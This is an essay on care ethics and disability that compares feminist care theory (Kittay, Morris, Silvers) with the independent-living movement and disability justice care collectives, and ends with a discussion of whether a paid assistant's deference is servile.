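Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from dependence and the work of meeting needs. It owes a lot to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that her colleagues had underrated women's moral development because they looked for reasoning about rights and rules, while women more often reasoned about relationships and responsibilities. Feminist philosophers then built theories around looking after children and sick or old people, which women had mostly done without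 pay. Many disabled people found these theories alarming.

### Silvers and Morris against care

The philosopher Anita Silvers, who had polio as a child, made an influential early case against care ethics. In *Reconciling Equality to Difference* (1995), she argues that replacing equality with caring repeats the repression of people whom society already pushes aside. She objects to the structure of helping, so her argument applies even when the helper is kind.

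The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Disability* argues that helpers choose how they help, but the people they help have no such choice, because if help is their only connection to others, turning it down leaves them alone. Suppose a neighbour brings a disabled woman soup every day at five. She dislikes soup and would rather eat at eight, but if she offends him she loses both her dinner and her visitor. So she thanks him, and after a year he is sure she loves it. Silvers adds that people in this position have to seem incompetent to keep the help coming, and submissive to be treated well.

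A woman who employs a cook can send the soup back, which is why the movement asked for money and legal rights instead of more kindness. It is also why Silvers thought an ethics of caring "threatens an even more oppressive paternalism". For equality, she proposed looking for practices that exclude disabled people because those practices developed to suit the non-disabled majority, rather than simply treating everyone alike. If most people had always used wheelchairs, nobody would have put steps in front of the town hall, so a ramp there is a correction to an unfair design, not a favour.

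Silvers's argument is strongest where help is the only tie between two people. A woman whose husband buttons her coat, by contrast, can tell him to stop without ending the marriage. The argument is therefore a good reason to ensure that nobody has to rely on a single helper's goodwill, but a weaker reason to distrust caring where people have other ties or can get help elsewhere.

Jenny Morris, a British researcher, was already a feminist when she became disabled at 33. She was angry about feminist research on "carers", which described what women lost by looking after relatives but excluded disabled women from the category of women. Some of the researchers proposed residential care for disabled and older people to free their female relatives to work. In a 1997 article, *Care or Empowerment?*, Morris concluded that people could not have both care and empowerment. In her view, caring for people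 meant assuming that they could not choose or control anything, which denied them their rights.

Morris changed her mind within four years. In *Impairment and disability* (2001), she still puts rights first, but she rejects Ratzka's comparison between depending on someone for intimate help and depending on a mechanic to service your car. She cites Julia Twigg's research on older people who need help with bathing, in which the helper is strong and dressed while the person being helped is frail and naked. The more personal the task, the more a helper can do to violate or protect someone's rights.

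A young man Morris met during her research seems to have influenced her. He had been at a residential school since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff all told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no, and he slept for much of the day. Later he moved back to his parents' home and began going to a day centre, where Morris found him wide awake. He now said yes by looking straight at people and no by looking away. Somebody had started from his right to communicate and looked for a way he could do it.

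The failure of facilitated communication is a good reason to want more evidence than a visitor's impression. Nobody was moving this man's eyes for him, so staff could easily check his answers by asking him about things that he knew and they didn't. If his answers pass that check, he gained more from attentive staff than he could have from a budget and the right to dismiss people.

Morris proposes an ethics of care based on human rights. Everyone has the same rights, but some people need extra help to use them. Help is unethical if it doesn't enable a person to state an opinion, take part in decisions that affect them and share in the life of their community. This standard applies equally to cash, services and help from a loving family.

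Her approach can also remove some apparent conflicts between the person who needs help and the person who gives it. British charities and researchers worried about "young carers", such as a girl who helps her disabled mother put on her shoes, and offered projects to support these children. Morris pointed out that the mother often had a legal right to practical help at home but wasn't getting it. If the council paid for an assistant, the girl could go out to play and her mother would have more control over her morning.

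### Kittay on dependence

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay writes on the subject as the mother of Sesha, who has cerebral palsy, seizures and a severe intellectual disability. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) describes Sesha at 40. She cannot speak or read and needs help with everything she does. She loves music, baths, good food and people.

Kittay admires what the movement achieved, but she thinks its ideal leaves out her daughter, Sesha. Judy Heumann, one of the movement's founders, called independence "a mind process" that doesn't depend on having a normal body. That definition suited Ed Roberts. But if dignity comes from making one's own decisions, Sesha can have very little of it, and ramps, budgets and laws against discrimination won't give her more. Kittay thinks the capacity to give and receive care is as much a source of human dignity as the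 capacity to reason. Ethics of Care's *Learning from my daughter*, a review of her 2019 book of that name, reports a related argument that parents understandably want a normal child, but ideas of what is normal usually give them too narrow a picture of a good life.

She also thinks independence is a fiction for everybody else. All of us begin life depending on others, many end it that way, and people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled". She therefore argues that a society should plan for dependence as an ordinary part of life. She suspects that officials promote independence to save money, because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cites as a problem the billions of dollars that dependency costs the country. Ratzka had suspected Swedish officials of the same motive.

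Kittay also worries about the helper. She thinks the American law treats care like food grown by farmers most people never meet, as something to obtain from whoever supplies it. But a care worker spends her days in someone's bedroom and bathroom. If she is a "mere instrument" of another person's independence, she has no independence of her own while she is there, and the movement has replaced one kind of oppression with another.

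Kittay uses "care" to mean work, an attitude and a virtue. The attitude is an emotional bond with someone and an investment in their well-being. She argues that a worker without it won't be open enough to notice what the other person needs, and the work will not be good care. She adds that help is care only if it suits the person who receives it. By that standard, the neighbour with the soup doesn't care for the woman, even if he means well.

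This is a good definition, but it doesn't answer Silvers's objection. The neighbour believes his soup is just what the woman needs, and she can risk correcting him only if she has money or other people to turn to.

Kittay has a better reply on inequality. People who are ill, or who face an expert, are not the equals of those who help them, and pretending that they are gives the stronger person no guidance on how to behave. Dependence can also bring people together. Gilligan found that some of the high-school girls she studied thought of dependence as the opposite of independence, and others as the opposite of isolation. Kittay tells the story of the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and could not cross a room without leaning on someone. He said the illness was the best thing that had ever happened to him, because it taught him to trust people. (Silvers might have pointed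 out that a famous comedian can choose whom to lean on.)

### Including the helper in the conversation

In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay argued that carers should meet people's "genuine needs" and "legitimate wants". Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman reviewed the book in early 2020 for the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. They praised her writing about her daughter, Sesha, but thought she was wrong about paid helpers. On their reading, she requires the person receiving care to include the carer as a participant in all interactions with others.

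A woman on a first date might have an assistant with her to cut up her food. She would like to flirt in near privacy, and the assistant may prefer thinking about her own weekend to talking to a stranger. If the assistant were required to take part, the woman would have to treat her as a guest at every meal, and the assistant would have to be sociable for her whole shift. Some assistants in British offices were quite content to go unnoticed.

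Kittay responded in the journal, and Mintz and Wasserman (2020) answered her in *Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman Reply*. Her wider theory supports part of what they object to. She describes care as a relationship in which both people have something to do, so the person being helped should accept help graciously. Interviewed for *Disability, dependency, and care*, an episode of the podcast Careful Thinking, she insisted that care has to be "completed" by being received. Someone who treats an assistant as an object is behaving badly, as Jody found when colleagues acted as if she weren't a human being.

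But the woman can avoid this by introducing her assistant, thanking her and not talking about her as if she were absent. None of that requires a three-way date, so Mintz and Wasserman are right to reject the broader rule.

The rule makes much more sense for Sesha. When a visitor comes, her caregiver may have to explain that Sesha's expression means she is enjoying the music. If the caregiver stayed out of it, the visitor and Sesha might hardly interact.

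### Attempts to combine the two

Tom Shakespeare, who later worked on the British studies of assistants and employers, tried to keep both rights and care. He supports personal assistance in *Helpful*, a chapter of his book *Help* (Shakespeare, 2000), but lists its limits. Some people don't want to be employers or can't manage the negotiation. Others find that once they have assistants and a suitable flat, they can't take a job in another town without losing both. He describes KeyRing, a London scheme in which a part-time worker gets free housing and other financial support for spending ten to twelve hours a week supporting a small network of people with learning difficulties. A network of ten cost about as much as one place in residential care.

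Shakespeare wants to replace independence with "negotiated autonomy", which accepts that everyone relies on others. A disabled person suggested to him that the typical believer in independence is a healthy teenage boy who has someone else to cook his meals and iron his shirts. Shakespeare also draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who asks helpers to consider the other person's position as that person expresses it, rather than imagine themselves in it. A worker who would hate to need help in the toilet may assume that her client hates it too, when the client is bothered only by the worker's cold hands.

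He goes too far when he claims that disabled people's limitations are not qualitatively different from anyone else's. Morris quotes this claim and rejects it, because someone who doesn't speak and needs help with every bodily function is in much greater danger of losing their rights than a teenager who can wear a creased shirt if their mother goes on strike.

In *(Inter)Dependence, Needs and Care* (2004), Nick Watson, Linda McKie and colleagues looked for common ground, using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's work on who has the power to say what people need. That question is useful for a scheme like the one in Arkansas, where nurses set the hours. They also stress interdependence, the view that everyone relies on others, so that help runs in many directions. This is true, but it doesn't settle who should give way when two people who rely on each other disagree.

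The Canadian researcher Christine Kelly studied a programme in Ontario that gives disabled people money to hire their own workers. Kelly (2016) argues that care remains in such programmes but is "moved", from being society's whole response to disability to being confined to certain periods of life. In an earlier article, *Building Bridges with Accessible Care* (2013), she drew on her experience as both friend and attendant to a disabled woman. She calls her idea accessible care, keeping the word "care" while admitting that it can mean oppression. She didn't aim to settle the debate, and her idea gives an attendant little guidance when the friend she works for tells her to do something she thinks unwise.

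The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol spent time in a diabetes clinic for *The Logic of Care* (2008). She contrasts a logic of choice, in which a patient picks an option and lives with the result, with a logic of care, in which people keep trying things and adjusting them. Suppose a patient and her nurse agree on a strict blood sugar target. A month later the patient has nearly fainted twice at work, so they loosen it. Neither of them could have known the right number beforehand. The patient does much of the work herself, testing her blood and injecting insulin, so receiving care doesn't make her passive.

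Mol's account fits everyday help better than a strict division between deciding and carrying out. Ruth and Sam seasoned the curry as Mol describes, by tasting it and adding a little more, but Ruth said when to stop. Adjusting together works best when both people want the same result, and in harder cases someone still needs the authority to say when to stop.

### What the two sides really disagree about

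Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Fine and Glendinning (2005) observe in *Dependence, independence or inter-dependence?* that research on care and research on dependency had developed largely separately. When Kittay calls independence a fiction, she means that nobody gets through life without help. Ratzka agreed that everyone needs help, but he used "independence" to mean control over one's life.

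The word "care" has the same problem. The movement used it to mean the helper's authority to decide, while Kittay uses it to mean attentive work that suits the person who receives it. The literature review *Politico-Epistemic Tensions Regarding Personal Assistance and Care for People with Disabilities* notes that many disabled people associate the word with oppression, while feminist theorists associate it with a route to political recognition. "Dependent" is also loaded. In *Dependency*, Kittay recalls the outcry in 2012 when the presidential candidate Mitt Romney applied the word to 47 percent of Americans.

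Even when the terms are clear, the two sides disagree about who has the final say. Kittay thinks cooperative, attentive relationships are a better alternative to paternalism than insisting on autonomy. They usually are, as long as people can agree. When discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, either the disabled person or the helper has to decide. Silvers and the movement say it should be the disabled person, if they are able to decide, but Kittay gives no clear answer. In the Careful Thinking interview, she acknowledged that it is hard to support people without letting their supporters dominate them. She had also come to see more promise in communities where people who need care look after one another. She credits this idea to disability advocates, and disability justice groups have developed it.

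They also disagree about whether a helper owes affection. Nobody can feel fond of someone on instruction, and an employer who pays for two hours of help with washing isn't entitled to love. Some employers would find it a nuisance. Kittay wants an emotional bond because she thinks helpers won't otherwise notice what people need. But the Norwegian assistant who could read a twitch of her employer's mouth attributed this to training. An employer can reasonably expect that kind of attention as part of the job.

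Training may not be enough when the disabled person can't train the assistant. Van der Weele (2025) argues in *'Why Bother?'* that the basic difficulty in caring for people with profound intellectual disabilities is doubt about what is in their minds, and so about whether the care has any point. In his fieldwork, he found that caregivers kept this doubt away by imagining the people they looked after as taking part in ordinary human life. A caregiver might hang up birthday decorations for a man who may not know what a birthday is. This supports Kittay's view that the work needs more than technique, though faith in the person can also mislead, as it seems to have done with the facilitators who typed other people's sentences.

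Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which disabled person each writer has in mind. Silvers was thinking of a competent adult whom other people treat as helpless, and Kittay was thinking of Sesha. Each chose an example that suits her argument and makes the other's look odd. Silvers's example leaves out people who can't direct a helper, and Kittay's makes it easy to forget how much it matters to be able to say no. Meeting people with different disabilities can change a writer's view, as it seems to have done for Morris. In 2005, Silvers herself proposed with Leslie Francis that justice be based on trust, because people who can't bargain or explain their decisions can still show whom they trust.

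Morris points out that most people with physical impairments are women over 60 with a chronic or progressive condition, who feel ill a lot of the time, so most disabled people are not much like either example. Someone like that may want to run everything on a good day and have her assistant take over on a bad one. She can arrange this in advance, as long as the assistant hands control back when she feels better.

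### A widow who wants to be left alone

Helen, a retired teacher with multiple sclerosis, has employed Grace as a personal assistant for six years. Helen's husband died in the spring. In June she tells Grace to let the phone ring, cancel choir practice and wash and dress her without chatting. Helen eats properly, takes her medicine and understands what she is asking for. By August nobody but her assistants has been in the house for six weeks. Moira, who sang beside her for twenty years, keeps leaving messages. Grace wonders whether to ring Moira.

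On the movement's view, Grace shouldn't ring Moira. A widow who can dress herself can keep to herself for a summer without an employee reporting on her, and Helen should have the same freedom. If Grace rings Moira, Helen will learn that the person who washes her is also watching her, and she may start pretending to be cheerful.

A care ethicist could well say that Grace should ring Moira. Kittay thinks ethics should chiefly try to prevent the severing of valued connections, and Grace can see one being severed. An assistant who dusts around a grieving woman for two months because nobody has told her to do anything else seems to be missing something important. Grace would talk to Helen first, but if that failed she might tell Moira that a visit could help. Kittay might hesitate, since care isn't complete if Helen refuses it.

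Grace should speak to Helen, but she shouldn't ring Moira without permission. She could mention at breakfast that Moira has left another message, and ask if Helen would like her to call back. This breaks the rule about chatting, but it would annoy Helen only briefly, and it offers her something she may have been too low to ask for. If Helen says no, Grace can ask again in a few weeks. Ringing Moira secretly would overrule someone who understands her own decision, and it would use information Grace has only because Helen can't wash without help.

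Grace doesn't have to be fond of Helen to do any of this, though fondness probably helps. If Helen stopped eating or talked about wanting to die, Grace should get help, as she should for a neighbour who isn't disabled.

Suppose Sesha stopped smiling at music and turned her face away from people. A caregiver who waited for instructions would be neglecting her. The caregiver should tell Sesha's mother the same day, have a doctor check Sesha for pain, and perhaps invite someone whose company Sesha has always enjoyed. If Sesha turned away from the visitor as well, the caregiver should send the visitor home and try again another day.

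## Organising help through mutual support instead of employment

Disability justice groups have tried to organise the kind of mutual care that Kittay came to find promising. Disabled people of colour and queer disabled people started the disability justice movement in the United States, and it stresses collective access and mutual support.

In 2005, Patty Berne, Mia Mingus and Stacey Milbern, who had worked in radical political groups that paid little attention to disability, began discussing a "second wave" of disability rights. In *Disability Justice*, Berne (2015) credits the first wave with real progress but criticises it for centring on white people's experiences and on people with mobility impairments, and for relying on lawsuits, which help only those who can use the law. Roberts, Evans and Ratzka fit much of this description. Berne developed these ideas at Sins Invalid, a performance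 project in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Two of the principles in Sins Invalid's *10 Principles of Disability Justice* concern daily help. Under "interdependence", people work to meet each other's needs "without always reaching for state solutions", because these extend the state's control over their lives. Under "collective access", needing help is nothing to be ashamed of, and people can meet the need privately or through a group, depending on what the person wants and what the group can manage. Help from a group can therefore run out when its members are tired, whereas a Swede with a legal right to assistance keeps that right regardless of her friends' energy.

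In *Changing the Framework*, Mingus (2010) rejects the older movement's goal, saying she is "not fighting for independence". She considers independence a myth because nobody manages alone. In a later lecture, she gave the example that somebody else made your shoes. She wants people to treat needing help as ordinary, and to share the work of arranging it instead of leaving it to the disabled person.

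### People the employer model leaves out

Disability justice writers also object that the employer model suits people who have citizenship, public funding and the confidence to manage staff. Loree Erickson, a disabled artist and activist, faced all three requirements when she moved from Virginia to Toronto. In *Interview with Loree Erickson About Her Care Collective*, she explains that she could get no public money for help because she was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

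After she became a permanent resident, she applied to Ontario's Direct Funding programme for money to hire her own helpers. She waited two and a half years, then spent four and a half hours in an interview to prove she could manage her own help. The assessors asked why anyone had to stay in the bathroom with her. She said she preferred it and might otherwise fall off the toilet. They suggested strapping her to it with a seatbelt so her helper could fold towels meanwhile.

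In Britain, according to Graby (2021), some funding for assistants goes only to people who have a paid job or study full-time. The writer Leah Lakshmi Piepzna-Samarasinha, who has taken part in several mutual support groups, describes others who miss out. Some earn slightly too much, and others fail the assessment because they can still cook and shop, though only slowly. Some parents won't let a care worker into the house because they fear losing their children.

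The criticism is strong on citizenship and money but weaker on confidence. A scheme can provide representatives and bookkeepers for people who lack confidence, as Arkansas did, but it does nothing for people it doesn't cover.

### Access intimacy

Mingus uses a wheelchair and has no paid attendants, so she relies on friends, colleagues and strangers. In 2011 she coined the term "access intimacy" for something she had felt with a few of them. The Longmore Institute's *Longmore Lecture 2017 Recap* (2017) quotes her definition, "that elusive, hard to describe feeling when someone else 'gets' your access needs". It can happen with a stranger or take years to build. Some of the people she has felt it with most strongly knew nothing about disability politics. She can feel it even when access fails, as when someone holds her hand while they both look at a place she can't get into.

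She calls the opposite "forced intimacy". The arm she leans on may belong to someone she would rather not touch. Strange men have pushed her through airports while making offensive comments. To get into an event, she may have to tell the organisers far more about her body than they need to know. She has also learned to keep people from getting annoyed with her, because non-disabled people won't help "unless they 'like' you".

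Paid assistants can also provide something like access intimacy. The Norwegian assistant who understood a twitch of her employer's mouth seems to have had it. But nobody can produce the feeling on demand, and Mingus admits that refusing to settle for worse help often leaves her with less help. So access intimacy is more useful for describing good help than for making sure someone turns up to give it.

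### Erickson's four shifts a day

A care collective is a group of people who share the work of helping one or more of its members. Erickson started hers in Richmond, Virginia, in 1999 with a few close friends. Public funding was too low to attract attendants, and many of the agency workers she got were homophobic. When she had queer friends over, some workers left early without telling her, so she had no way to get to the toilet or into bed.

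When she described the collective in 2018, it had 25 to 35 members in Toronto. They covered four shifts a day, or 28 a week, helping her to wash, dress, use the toilet and get in and out of bed. Most members did about one shift a week. Some had a regular slot (Lisa stayed over every Tuesday night), and people who couldn't plan ahead filled the gaps. A few members shared the coordinating, because organising 28 shifts was too much work for one person.

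When Erickson travels, she or her supporters ask for local volunteers by email and on Facebook. Before one trip to Washington and Richmond, she sent her friends a message to forward. She wrote that she weighed about 130 pounds, that anyone worried about lifting her could come with a friend, and that she usually needed the toilet at about noon, at five, at bedtime and on waking. Volunteers didn't need experience, because she would talk them through what to do.

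She still directs her helpers, much as a disabled employer would, but they have no wage or contract, and she helps them too. A member who has just been through a break-up, for example, may sit on the bathroom floor and tell her about it while she is on the toilet.

### Detroit and the Bay Area

In 2010 Mingus, Milbern and Piepzna-Samarasinha were going to attend two large activist gatherings in Detroit and were worried about getting through them. Three weeks beforehand, they invited other disabled people to exchange help with them. The group had 23 people, almost all of them disabled, and about half were strangers to Mingus.

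They organised themselves into "pods", each made up of a disabled person and the helpers that person already trusted. Pods told each other what they needed and could offer. Some people could fetch food, and others had a credit card or were good at coordinating. One member who could walk easily took a spare wheelchair to a restaurant a mile away and brought it back loaded with everybody's dinner.

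That autumn, several of them tried to set up a permanent mutual-support group in the Bay Area for disabled queer and trans people of colour. At the first meeting, one member asked what each of them would need in order to accept help. Nearly everyone was keen to give help but reluctant to ask for it. Some had known only abusive care. Piepzna-Samarasinha had cleaned houses for a living and happily did chores for sick friends, but couldn't imagine asking a friend to clean her toilet.

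The members' disabilities didn't complement each other as well as they had in Detroit. A wheelchair user may need someone to lift her onto the toilet every four to six hours. Someone with a fluctuating illness may be too weak to lift her, or may have to cancel an hour beforehand. When one member was moving house, the group asked people to carry boxes, bring food or just keep the others company. Piepzna-Samarasinha was too tired to get out of bed and too poor to bring food, and wondered if this made her a bad member.

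Members who cancelled less than others felt they were doing all the work. Many had expected people so like themselves to understand them automatically, so they took missed help as betrayal. They were also used to being the only person in the room who objected to ableism, the treatment of non-disabled people as the standard, and some heard any disagreement as an attack. The group broke up after a year of meeting about twice a week.

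Members with fluctuating illnesses could contribute more easily online. Sick and Disabled Queers, a Facebook group that also began in 2010, let people help from bed whenever they felt well enough. They mailed each other spare inhalers, gave advice on benefit hearings and raised money to replace stolen wheelchairs. The group went from one moderator to six so that others could take over when one was ill. Disability Debrief describes similar help at Revival Disability India, an online queer collective whose members help each other find medicines and wheelchair-friendly restaurants. However, online groups cannot provide physical help, such as lifting someone onto the toilet.

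Piepzna-Samarasinha also describes groups that form after an accident. A cyclist gets hit by a car, and her friends set up a calendar, cook meals and visit the hospital. A few weeks later they begin to drift away, though she may still need help.

### Comparing collectives with paid assistance

Erickson has never been stuck in her wheelchair overnight, and she finds that her members miss far fewer shifts than agency workers did. But hiring one's own helpers also reduced missed visits in Arkansas, so her members may be reliable because she chose them, and paid assistants she chose herself might have been just as reliable.

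Having so many members also makes it easier to cover cancelled shifts. If each member cancels one shift in twenty, a schedule of 28 shifts a week will have an average of 1.4 cancellations a week. If the coordinators can fill nine out of ten of these gaps, about seven shifts a year will still go uncovered. An employer with four assistants has fewer people to call, but she can offer double pay for Christmas morning. Even one uncovered shift a year would be too many for a physically disabled friend of Piepzna-Samarasinha's, who said she could die if a helper didn't turn up.

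A collective offers less privacy than a small paid team. Thirty people see Erickson undressed, and many of them know her friends. She enjoys the company, but other disabled people would rather have a helper they never meet socially.

Mutual support also makes it harder to avoid feeling grateful. Piepzna-Samarasinha's friend didn't want her use of the toilet to depend on "being liked or loved by the community". Piepzna-Samarasinha admires Erickson's collective but thinks it helps that Erickson is white, outgoing and willing to listen to members' troubles. She hasn't seen many collectives like it for poor Black and brown people in Toronto who are autistic or chronically ill. She adds that years of mistreatment leave some disabled people bitter and hard to like. This is awkward for disability justice, because keeping thirty friends coming back takes charm as well as the confidence needed to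 manage staff.

The size of the group gives Erickson some protection. She can risk annoying a helper, unlike the woman whose neighbour brings her soup. If she stops giving a volunteer shifts, she loses about one shift of help a week. He loses no income, so she avoids the worst problem with dismissing a paid assistant. But he may be another member's partner. In a group of only three sick friends who do everything for each other, one quarrel can leave them all without help.

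The clearest advantage of a collective is that people without funding can use it, if they have enough friends. But it relies on a lot of unpaid work. If each of Erickson's 28 shifts took an hour and paid $18, they would cost $504 a week, or about $26,000 a year. A government looking for savings might leave this work to volunteers. Piepzna-Samarasinha warns that poor and working-class women and feminine queer people can end up doing most of it, and advises groups to check regularly who is doing the work.

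### The independent-living movement's reply

The older movement can reply that by independence it meant control over one's life, never self-sufficiency. *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology* (Stramondo, 2016) quotes the historian Paul Longmore, who wrote that disabled people prize "not self-sufficiency but self-determination". Longmore added that they value interdependence over independence, so he saw no conflict between controlling one's life and relying on others. In *What "Independence" Actually Means When You Can't Get Out of Bed Alone*, the disabled blogger thesteveway considers himself extremely independent because he hires and directs the people who help him. Mingus's objection to the "myth of independence" therefore applies to people who think they manage alone, but not to Ratzka. Berne grants that the call for independence "pried disabled people from systems of patronage".

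The movement's better reply is that people who pay for help don't have to rely on favours. A woman who employs a night assistant can ask for a third glass of water at four in the morning without worrying about trying a friend's patience. Piepzna-Samarasinha came to see the appeal of this after months of looking after someone close to her while ill herself. A county service offered them 24 hours of free emergency help, and the woman on the phone said many people found it easier to accept help from a paid worker than to ask a friend to cook and clean. The person she was looking after asked why all their friends were burning each other out instead of using the service.

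But payment doesn't remove all the emotional work. *'Plenty of Disabled People Care'* (2024), a study of disabled people in Ireland, found that they put emotional effort into supporting their paid assistants and also looked after relatives, friends and neighbours. *Nothing about "Us" without Whom?* (2020), based on 19 interviews about directly funded attendant services, argues that the ideal of independence hides how much this work depends on relationships.

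A collective can also pay some of its members. Erickson now uses her public funding this way, while other members still volunteer. She had wanted the funding partly to help members who were struggling financially. She calls the combination "interesting and complicated", and it could well be complicated if some members are paid for work that others do free. When a missed shift would be dangerous, a paid assistant with a paid backup seems safer, and friends could then cover what the budget doesn't.

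### How thin the evidence is

The fullest study of care collectives is Akemi Nishida's book *Just Care* (2022), which also covers Medicaid home care. According to Booktopia, Nishida used interviews, focus groups and participant observation with disabled people and care workers. According to a review in Wordgathering, collectives have multiplied in North America since the 2000s. Some fill gaps in public services, and others focus more on shared experiences and events. Nishida calls the relationships in them "messy dependency", because people don't get back exactly what they give.

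Kennedy-Driver (2023) notes in *Review of Just Care by Akemi Nishida* that Nishida writes as a member of a collective. A member can see things people would hide from a visiting researcher but is less likely to come across groups that collapsed early. Other research is smaller still, such as a toolkit made with the Disability Justice Network of Ontario that drew on workshops and focus groups but only one individual interview with a person who receives care.

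The pandemic produced more research, but mostly on a different kind of group. More than 4,000 mutual aid groups had formed in the United Kingdom by late 2020, according to *Affect, dis/ability and the pandemic*, which cites some evidence that they reached disabled people. *Rehearsing post-Covid-19 citizenship* (O'Dwyer, Souza and Beascoechea-Seguí, 2022) reports interviews with 29 members of such groups. *'All together now'* (Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 volunteers in south-east England, who often said that they intended to go on helping. But fetching a neighbour's prescriptions during a lockdown is much easier than lifting her out of bed every week for years. Erickson's collective kept going through the pandemic, and she remembers the shifts as a comfort when everyone was frightened.

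None of this research measured how often collectives miss shifts, how many people get hurt, or how long the groups last compared with paid arrangements. Erickson's collective has lasted about 25 years, which is partly why people have heard of it, while the one in the Bay Area lasted a year. Nobody knows which lifespan is more typical. Collectives that organise shifts on a shared calendar could at least count the shifts nobody took.

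## Judging whether an assistant's deference is servile

The friends in Loree Erickson's collective are clearly not her servants. It is less clear whether a paid assistant is servile when she does similar work in silence, lets her employer take the credit and places herself at the bottom of a "power pyramid". Servility is deference that shows someone doesn't understand or value their own equal moral standing. If the job required servility, disabled people would have gained control of their lives by teaching their assistants to think less of themselves.

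### Hill's three characters

*Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991), an essay the philosopher Thomas Hill first published in 1973, begins with a puzzle. Many people feel that servility can be as much a vice as arrogance, but if a submissive person sacrifices only his own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

Hill describes three characters. The Uncle Tom (an insulting name for a Black man who submits to white people) steps aside for white people, doesn't object when less qualified white men take jobs he deserves, and is grateful for whatever they leave him. The Self-Deprecator says nothing when others take advantage of him, because he thinks his failings mean he deserves no better. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, counts those she does form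 as less important than his, and is "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

In Hill's view, the Uncle Tom, the Self-Deprecator and the Deferential Wife all fail to appreciate their equal basic rights. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, explains that this can happen because someone doesn't know she is an equal, or because she values that status less than she should. The Uncle Tom doesn't realise he has the same rights as a white man. The Self-Deprecator treats rights as something people have to earn. His low opinion of his talents may be accurate, but basic rights don't depend on talent. The Deferential Wife may believe that women have a duty to serve their husbands, or she may know that she has an equal say and not care about it.

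A wife who gladly defers to her husband can still be servile, because people can waive a right only if they know they have it. A tenant who lets her landlord keep the deposit is giving him a gift only if she knows the money is hers. Similarly, a wife who has never imagined that her wishes might count as much as her husband's hasn't chosen to put them second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an objective view of self-respect. On this view, a person who thinks her interests matter less than other people's lacks self-respect, even if she finds the arrangement fitting. On a subjective view, she has self-respect as long as she doesn't put up with treatment she considers unworthy of her. The less she thinks she is due, the easier it then is to keep her self-respect, which is an awkward result for the subjective view.

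Hill solves his puzzle with an idea from Kant, who counted servility among the ways of failing to respect oneself. Hill agrees that it sounds absurd to say that people violate their own rights. But he argues that morality gives everyone equal standing, so someone who respects morality has to respect her own standing as well as other people's. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, summarises Hill as concluding that failing to value one's moral rights properly violates a duty to oneself.

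This account doesn't condemn service. A man who steps aside because a mob would otherwise beat him may know exactly what he is due. To judge an assistant, we need to know what she thinks, and watching her fetch and carry won't tell us. (Hill's account also assumes someone who has rights to undervalue, so it doesn't apply directly to a machine built to defer.)

### Westlund's test

The philosopher Andrea Westlund asks instead whether a woman like the Deferential Wife governs herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Westlund compares the wife with the "Angel in the House", Virginia Woolf's portrait of a woman so selfless that if there was a draught, "she sat in it".

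In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) restates her 2003 test for whether a person governs herself, which is whether she holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on. Suppose a friend asks a wife why she gave up her job for her husband's. If she takes the question as hers to answer, she may well govern herself, even if her answer is poor. If she defers so deeply that she takes it as a question for her husband, she doesn't govern herself, because although she may be able to argue for her choice, she doesn't expect herself to.

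Her answer needn't convince anyone, but she must be open to finding that she can't defend what she does. Someone who has a prepared answer but can't imagine being wrong therefore fails. A person nobody has challenged can still pass if she would answer a challenge if one came.

We need to apply the test carefully to assistants. If a waiter asks an assistant what her employer would like, "Ask him" is the right reply, and Ed Roberts would have welcomed it. The same reply is a bad sign if her sister asks why she lets him shout at her, because that question is about her own life.

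Hill and Westlund can reach different verdicts about the same person. A proud wife who defends her role thoughtfully and listens to objections meets Westlund's standard for governing herself, but Hill would still call her servile if she thinks women matter less than men. It is useful to ask both whether an assistant is wrong about what she is worth and whether she has stopped thinking for herself.

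Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, objects that people must see themselves as competent and worthy to answer before they can hold themselves answerable. This could matter for an assistant who has spent years hearing that she is too uneducated to have an opinion. Westlund accepts that severe self-doubt can undermine autonomy but doesn't think answering for oneself requires any particular belief about one's worth.

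In *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, Lee (2022) favours Westlund's approach but warns that it can overrate people who express themselves well and hide the effects of oppression. An assistant working in her third language may struggle to explain a choice she understands perfectly.

### The case for the assistant

The movement's defence of the assistant can take the form of an argument:

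1. The decisions she carries out concern her employer's life.
2. By deferring on them, she recognises her employer's authority over that life.
3. Her deference covers only certain matters and certain hours.
4. She gets paid for it, and she can end it by leaving the job.
5. She keeps a life and views of her own.
6. So she can defer without misunderstanding or undervaluing her own equal standing.

The first premise is true of most instructions, though the employer's choice of hours also shapes the assistant's day. Some instructions have little to do with the employer, as when a Norwegian assistant had to mow a neighbour's lawn. The premise therefore supports letting the employer decide what help she gets and how, but not letting her set the terms of the job by herself.

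The second premise faces a harder objection. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, defines practical deference as treating someone's desire for a thing as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robbery victim has to treat the robber's wishes this way, whether he demands her money or tells her to stand on one leg. The Deferential Wife treats her husband's wishes the same way without any threat. Garnett thinks she has put herself under another person's rule, and that this reduces her autonomy even if she chose it freely.

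He distinguishes this from trusting an expert. Suppose a patient learns that her doctor has a grudge against her and wants her to take the wrong medicine. If she still trusts the doctor's expertise, she will take whatever the doctor really judges best for her, so she is following the doctor's judgment and not the doctor's wishes. He also distinguishes deference from love. A father may let his toddler wear her red shoes because having some control over what she wears is good for her. But if he gave great weight to her wishes regardless of her interests, he would be subservient to her.

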